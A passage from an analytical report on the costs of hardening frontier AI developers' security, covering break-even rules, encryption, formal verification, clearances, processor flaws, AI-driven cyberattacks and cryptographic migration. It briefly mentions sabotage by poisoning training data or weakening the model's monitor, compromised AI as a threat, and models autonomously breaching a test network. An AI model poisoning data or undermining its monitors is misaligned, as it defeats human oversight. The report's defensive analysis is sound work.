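The rule so far covers only theft. Sabotage adds a similar term, the fall in its probability times the months of delay it would cause. If hardening also cuts the chance of a three-month setback from 40 percent to 10 percent, it saves another 0.9 months on average, which raises the break-even slowdown from 10 percent to almost 14 percent.

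Some sabotage wouldn't cause a delay but could do severe damage even if the developer stayed far ahead of everyone else. For example, an attacker might poison the training data or weaken the system that monitors the model. A bandwidth cap wouldn't prevent this, because it limits what leaves the network and the attacker only has to get something in.

A few months of lead may also matter less than the rule implies. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. If he is right, a small lead at the frontier may have little effect on the competition between the two countries, and who else obtains a dangerous model matters more.

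A state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists and criminals. Other thieves might sell it, publish it or protect it badly. Shutting out any attacker leaves fewer ways for the model to spread, so SL4 would be useful even if it couldn't stop the most capable state.

Hardening can't keep a capability scarce for long if open-weight models reach it about four months later. The delay may be longer for the most dangerous abilities, as K3's weak hacking results suggest. Software companies could use those months to find and fix flaws before many attackers had a model that could exploit them. That benefit doesn't depend on which country is ahead, so a developer could have good reason to harden even when, by the break-even rule, it would lose some of its lead.

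## Does the burden shrink as practice matures?

Some of the burden should shrink. Encryption and software checks have become much cheaper over the past two decades because engineers can do the work once and copy the result to every machine. Background checks and secure buildings haven't, because most of the work has to be repeated for each person and each site. AI is now speeding up the software work, but it is also making attacks cheaper, so a developer may have to buy more protection just to stay as safe as it was.

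### How web encryption became almost free

When a browser opens an encrypted web page, the server proves its identity with a certificate. The two computers then use slow public-key mathematics to agree on a secret key for encrypting everything they send. This procedure is called TLS. In 2002, Coarfa, Druschel and Wallach of Rice University found that a web server handled roughly a third to a ninth as many requests with TLS as without it. Many companies encrypted only their login and payment pages.

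In January 2010, Google turned on encryption by default for all Gmail users. Adam Langley, one of its engineers, reported later that year that the change had required no extra machines or special hardware. Encryption used less than 1 percent of the servers' processing and added less than 2 percent to network traffic.

Engineers reduced each part of the cost in a different way:

| Source of the cost | What reduced it |
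|---|---|
| Public-key calculations at the start | Faster processors, more efficient mathematics, and shortcuts for returning visitors |
| Encrypting the data | Special instructions that Intel built into its processors from 2010 |
| Messages back and forth before the page loads | A version of TLS published in 2018, which needs one exchange instead of two |
| Buying and renewing certificates | Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that began issuing them free and automatically in 2015 |

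Langley thought the worry about speed might have been justified ten years earlier, so some of the fear was out of date. People could make the same mistake about SL5. For example, a developer that still relied on Lee and colleagues' early emulation would greatly overestimate how much protection slows training on today's chips.

Web encryption also had an enormous market. Almost every website needed it, so Intel could spread the cost of its new instructions over many processors. Confidential computing has a fairly wide market too, since banks and hospitals want it. But very few customers need an accelerator that resists physical attack by a state, so chip makers have less reason to make that resistance a standard feature.

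### Are protected AI chips following the same path?

So far, protection has improved more than its performance overhead has. With well-tuned software, the typical performance loss on Nvidia's Blackwell chips is about the same as on Hopper, but Blackwell also protects the links between accelerators. The largest measured improvement came from the software fixes that Asad and Grunseid tested.

Web encryption got faster with every new generation of processors. Faster AI chips don't bring the same benefit, because most of the delay that security adds comes from moving data across a protected boundary rather than from arithmetic. The best remedy is to make fewer exchanges, which also worked for TLS in 2018. The overhead will probably fall when engineers find ways to do that.

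### What it took to prove one kernel correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software has certain properties. Someone writes a precise specification of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code always meets the specification, and a small program checks every step. The proof applies to every input covered by the specification, while testing can only try some of the possible inputs.

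The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach) with about 8,700 lines of code. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, estimates that the project took about 25 person-years, including about 20 for verification. The total included a lot of new research and new tools, and the group thinks it could do the whole job again in less than 10 person-years.

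microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post from the same group, puts the cost of the work at less than $400 per line, excluding one-time investments in tools. A comparable kernel without proofs had cost a third to a half as much. But an industry rule of thumb for high-level security certification was $1,000 per line, or about $8.7 million for a kernel of this size, and Trustworthy Systems argues that such a certificate would give less assurance than proof. If the rule of thumb was right, proof was already cheaper than high-level certification, though ordinary customers had little reason to pay for either.

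In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a chain of proofs from a specification of the kernel's behavior, through the source code, to the binary code that the processor executes. They also proved that the kernel correctly enforces access rights, so one program can't get at another's data without permission.

### Why 123 libraries are not 123 kernels

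In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse) in a project with the company Theorem.

The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote the proofs. The proofs total about 180 million lines; a binary with 18,000 instructions required about 600,000. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in a widely used library for reading XML files.

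Dividing seL4's 20 person-years by the time Claude took would give an impressive but meaningless number, because the two projects proved different things.

| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof establishes | The kernel does what its specification requires and enforces access rights | The test program exits without a crash, memory error or failed internal check |
| Code covered | The kernel | What 239 test entry points can reach |
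| Input size | Whatever the kernel's interface accepts | Under 64 megabytes |
| Source of the specification | Researchers wrote it for the kernel | Existing fuzz tests |
| Was the code designed for proof? | Yes | No |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the newer proofs. A library that always returned the wrong answer could still pass if it never crashed, and so could a password check that accepted every password. But ruling out memory errors is valuable because they are among the most common ways into a system. Claude's task was also harder than the seL4 proof in one respect, because the libraries, unlike the seL4 kernel, hadn't been designed to make the proof manageable.

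Claude went further with one component, proving that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard. That is closer to what the seL4 team proved, though a whole operating system has no such clear standard to follow.

Most AI servers also use a different kind of processor from the one in these proofs. Claude worked with a mathematical model of RISC-V, a relatively simple design, while the Intel and AMD processors that host AI accelerators use x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes x86 as notably harder to model. In the same month, his company and its partner published what they believe is the first complete proof of this kind for a Linux program on x86. Extending such proofs to accelerator code would also require a model of the accelerator.

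### What would cheaper proofs do for SL5?

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification much cheaper. Kleppmann argued convincingly that AI suits the job because the proof checker will reject any nonsense a model writes, and the model can then try again. A developer therefore doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, which matters when one of the threats is a compromised AI.

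Anyone relying on a proof still has to trust its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove and modeling the system accurately. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the password example suggests they are right.

Some parts of SL5 would be easy to specify. A bandwidth cap's control software must never let out more than a fixed amount of data per second, and a program that unpacks outside data must never write beyond its own memory. Both programs are small and rarely change, so a developer could prove them correct once and rely on the proofs for years.

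Researchers' own code is much harder. Every useful experiment on a model releases some information that depends on its weights, and no simple rule separates a harmless chart from one that hides part of the model. A proof could still confirm that an experiment reads only the files it declares and sends results only to the approved place. If that cut the hour of testing and signing in the earlier example to three minutes, 20 corrections would take one hour of waiting instead of 20. Human reviewers could then spend their time on what the results might reveal.

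### Costs that didn't fall

Clearances don't appear to have become faster. Skunk Works employees waited three to six months on average in 1995, while contractors' employees now wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance, although these figures cover different groups. Agencies have become faster at accepting each other's clearance decisions, which now takes days but once could take months. This avoids a repeated check but doesn't speed up the original investigation.

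It is harder to tell whether secure buildings are getting cheaper. Recent prices of roughly $500 to $1,000 per square foot overlap with the $680 to $930 that the Army Corps' worksheet gives in 2012 prices. Prices could have fallen after adjusting for inflation, but the two ranges may not cover the same work. There is little reason to expect costs to drop steeply. Each site needs its own skilled builders, supervision and tests, and owners of older facilities have to pay for changes when the government revises its standard.

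Paperwork has probably become more expensive. The US government's reported spending on its classification system rose from $7.7 billion in 2005 to more than $18.3 billion in 2017, far faster than inflation. That total covers computers and guards as well as paperwork. But officials tend to add rules after a failure and seldom remove any, as when the Pentagon added outside assessments of contractors' cybersecurity. AI can draft most of the documents, but auditors may then ask for more.

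All three costs involve people making judgments about a particular person or place. Engineers can reuse a proof on many computers, but investigators have to interview each new applicant's former colleagues. AI might help investigators search records faster, and more frequent automated checks could replace some periodic reviews, but these changes would have less effect on the time it takes to find and interview people.

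### The slowdown from fixing Spectre and Meltdown

The burden can also return after engineers think they have dealt with it. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, these processors start on instructions before it is clear that the program needs them. They discard any unnecessary work, but that work leaves traces in the chip's fast memory, and an attacker can learn secrets by measuring how long later operations take.

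Software companies had to work around a feature that made processors fast. In early 2018, Red Hat, a Linux company, measured the resulting slowdowns at between under 2 percent and 19 percent. Programs that constantly made calls to the operating system, such as databases, slowed the most, while long calculations slowed very little.

Four years later, *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) compared several generations of processors. For work that relies heavily on the operating system, the loss of speed had fallen by as much as a factor of ten, to about 3 percent on modern chips, because manufacturers had changed the hardware. On a test of JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, a loss of about 20 percent remained because new hardware had not removed the need for those fixes.

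New flaws of the same kind kept appearing. In 2022, Wikner and Razavi of ETH Zurich published the Retbleed attack and found that fixing it added 14 to 39 percent overhead on affected processors. A company with those machines could lose in one day much of what it had gained from years of improvements, unless it accepted the risk.

AI accelerators do most of their arithmetic without the host processor, so a slower host would slow a well-tuned training run only a little. It would slow the small experiments that already wait on the host for every command much more. Confidential computing also depends on Intel's and AMD's protections, and a serious new flaw in them could force a developer to slow its hosts or stop using them for covered models. A sensible budget would therefore include some spare computing power even if the current overhead is low.

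### AI on both sides

OpenAI expects its models "to soon drive most security work", including defense against other models. It is already investing in using them to run continuous simulated attacks on the boundaries of its research environment. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells the models, and it gave no figure for the share of security work they do.

In both budgets for the $50 billion campus, security engineers and red teams account for two thirds of yearly spending. If AI halved those costs, the yearly total would fall from $180 million to $120 million in the low budget and from $900 million to $600 million in the high one, not counting the cost of the AI's computing power. AI could also ease the shortage of specialists.

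Attackers can use the same abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, although nobody had planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

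| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. A typical success cost 61 percent less with the newer model than with the older one, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. Even the higher figure is within the $1,000 budget RAND assigns to an amateur attacking an SL1 system.

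These figures understate what a real attack would cost. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A real attacker might have to steal a model or get around its safeguards, and then avoid detection. The figures also cover only the use of the model, while a state attacking an SL5 developer would probably need insiders or altered hardware too. They are still measured costs for a task that would otherwise need skilled people.

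Cheap automated attacks help a developer test its own security. At $168 a run, the developer could attack a network like AISI's every day for about $61,000 a year, compared with $20 million for the four red-team tests in the low budget. The automated runs couldn't replace those tests, because they wouldn't include bribing a guard or tampering with a chip, but they could free the human testers to try attacks that software can't carry out.

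However, flaws also have to be repaired once they are found. In the public ledger of flaws that Claude has found, Anthropic (2026) notes that the volunteers and companies who maintain open-source software are receiving more reports. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers knew about. An AI developer can repair its own programs but depends on others to repair much of the software it uses. Under the draft SL5 standard, each repair to a weight enclave also has to pass testing and signing, so many repairs at once could lengthen the queue for researchers' code.

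Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, though it thinks attackers might have the advantage in the short term. It cites fuzz testing, which people once feared would mainly help attackers and which is now an essential tool for defenders. The comparison is encouraging for software that developers can fix before release, but less so for old industrial equipment, which owners find difficult to update. Hackers used to need a lot of time to understand the machinery in water systems and power plants, but AI is drastically cutting that time, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Data centers use similar controls for cooling and power, so they may become easier to sabotage too.

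The tools also spread as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI found that the open models trailed in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that lag holds, anyone could download a model roughly equal to GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models made in 2026.

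A given defense can therefore get cheaper while stopping a given attacker gets more expensive. A developer might spend half as much on each code review but need three times as many. Cheap software attacks also increase the value of measures that don't depend on flawless software, such as guards, air gaps and bandwidth caps. Some of these are among the measures least likely to get cheaper.

### Replacing the encryption itself

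Even encryption, the best example of a falling cost, can suddenly require new spending. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their systems to those standards over several years, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner.

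The statement gives no cost. For scale, the White House estimated in 2024 that moving the US government's priority systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The forecast covers a far larger and older collection of computers, so it can't be converted into a price for an AI company. Most of the work is finding every place that uses the old methods and testing the replacements. Doing it in months instead of years takes engineers away from other security projects.

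Once companies have moved to the new cryptographic standards, the extra running cost should be small. One of the new standard signatures is about 3,300 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type, but a connection needs only a few of them. The new standards cover how computers agree on keys and sign messages, and companies can usually keep their existing method of encrypting data.

The new cryptographic methods could become more expensive as AI finds weaknesses in them too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering. The attack halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys, so users would need keys twice as large to stay equally safe. CyberScoop reports that this would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so finding the weakness early avoided a costly replacement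 later.

Hardware could make it harder to replace a cryptographic algorithm in the future. Special processor instructions helped reduce the computing power that web encryption needs, and Nvidia likewise builds secret keys and signature checks into its accelerators. A developer can update a program in hours but may have to replace a chip that can check only one kind of signature. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the algorithms with weaknesses, so it isn't public whether current accelerators use them.

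### Is it cheaper to build security in early?

Spectre gives the clearest evidence, at least for hardware, that security is less of a burden when it is designed in than when it is added later. For the same kind of work, fixes added to existing processors caused up to ten times the slowdown of protection in newer designs. The seL4 team also planned its kernel around the proof from the start. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 support the same conclusion.

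Security doesn't always have to be planned from the start. Companies added encryption to millions of existing websites, and Claude proved properties of software libraries whose authors had never planned for such proofs. AI should make additions like these even cheaper. Early planning therefore matters most for things that are hard to change later, such as walls, cooling openings and chips. Software security can often wait, provided that the software's parts can be replaced. Leaving space in a building for new network encryptors, or designing a chip to accept a new kind of signature, would help a developer adapt if it had planned for the wrong threat.

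The evidence suggests these trends over the next several years:

| Part of the burden | Likely cost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reviewing code | Much lower per program | AI can write proofs, and a small program can check them |
| Encryption and confidential computing | Lower, with occasional jumps | Better software and chips, but new flaws |
| Searching for flaws | Lower per test, perhaps not in total | Attackers get the same tools |
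| Vetting, guards and escorts | Flat or higher | The work grows with the number of people and sites |
| Shielded buildings | Mostly flat | Each site needs its own construction and tests |
| Isolated research | Uncertain | Better tools help, but the restrictions remain |

These are judgments based on past trends, not measurements. Applied to the illustrative budgets, they suggest that the one-time cost won't fall drastically. Offices, data halls and shielded racks make up about 55 percent of it in both the low and high budgets, so more than half would remain even if the security features in chips, the design work and the software became free.

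The same limit applies to research time. In the earlier example of a five-day research cycle, security slowed research by about 38 percent. If AI cut the one-day wait for approval to one hour, the slowdown would still be 30 percent. If better tools also let the affected work take only a quarter longer instead of twice as long, the slowdown would drop to 11 percent. Faster approval is probably easier to achieve, but a developer would gain more from giving researchers good tools inside the isolated network.
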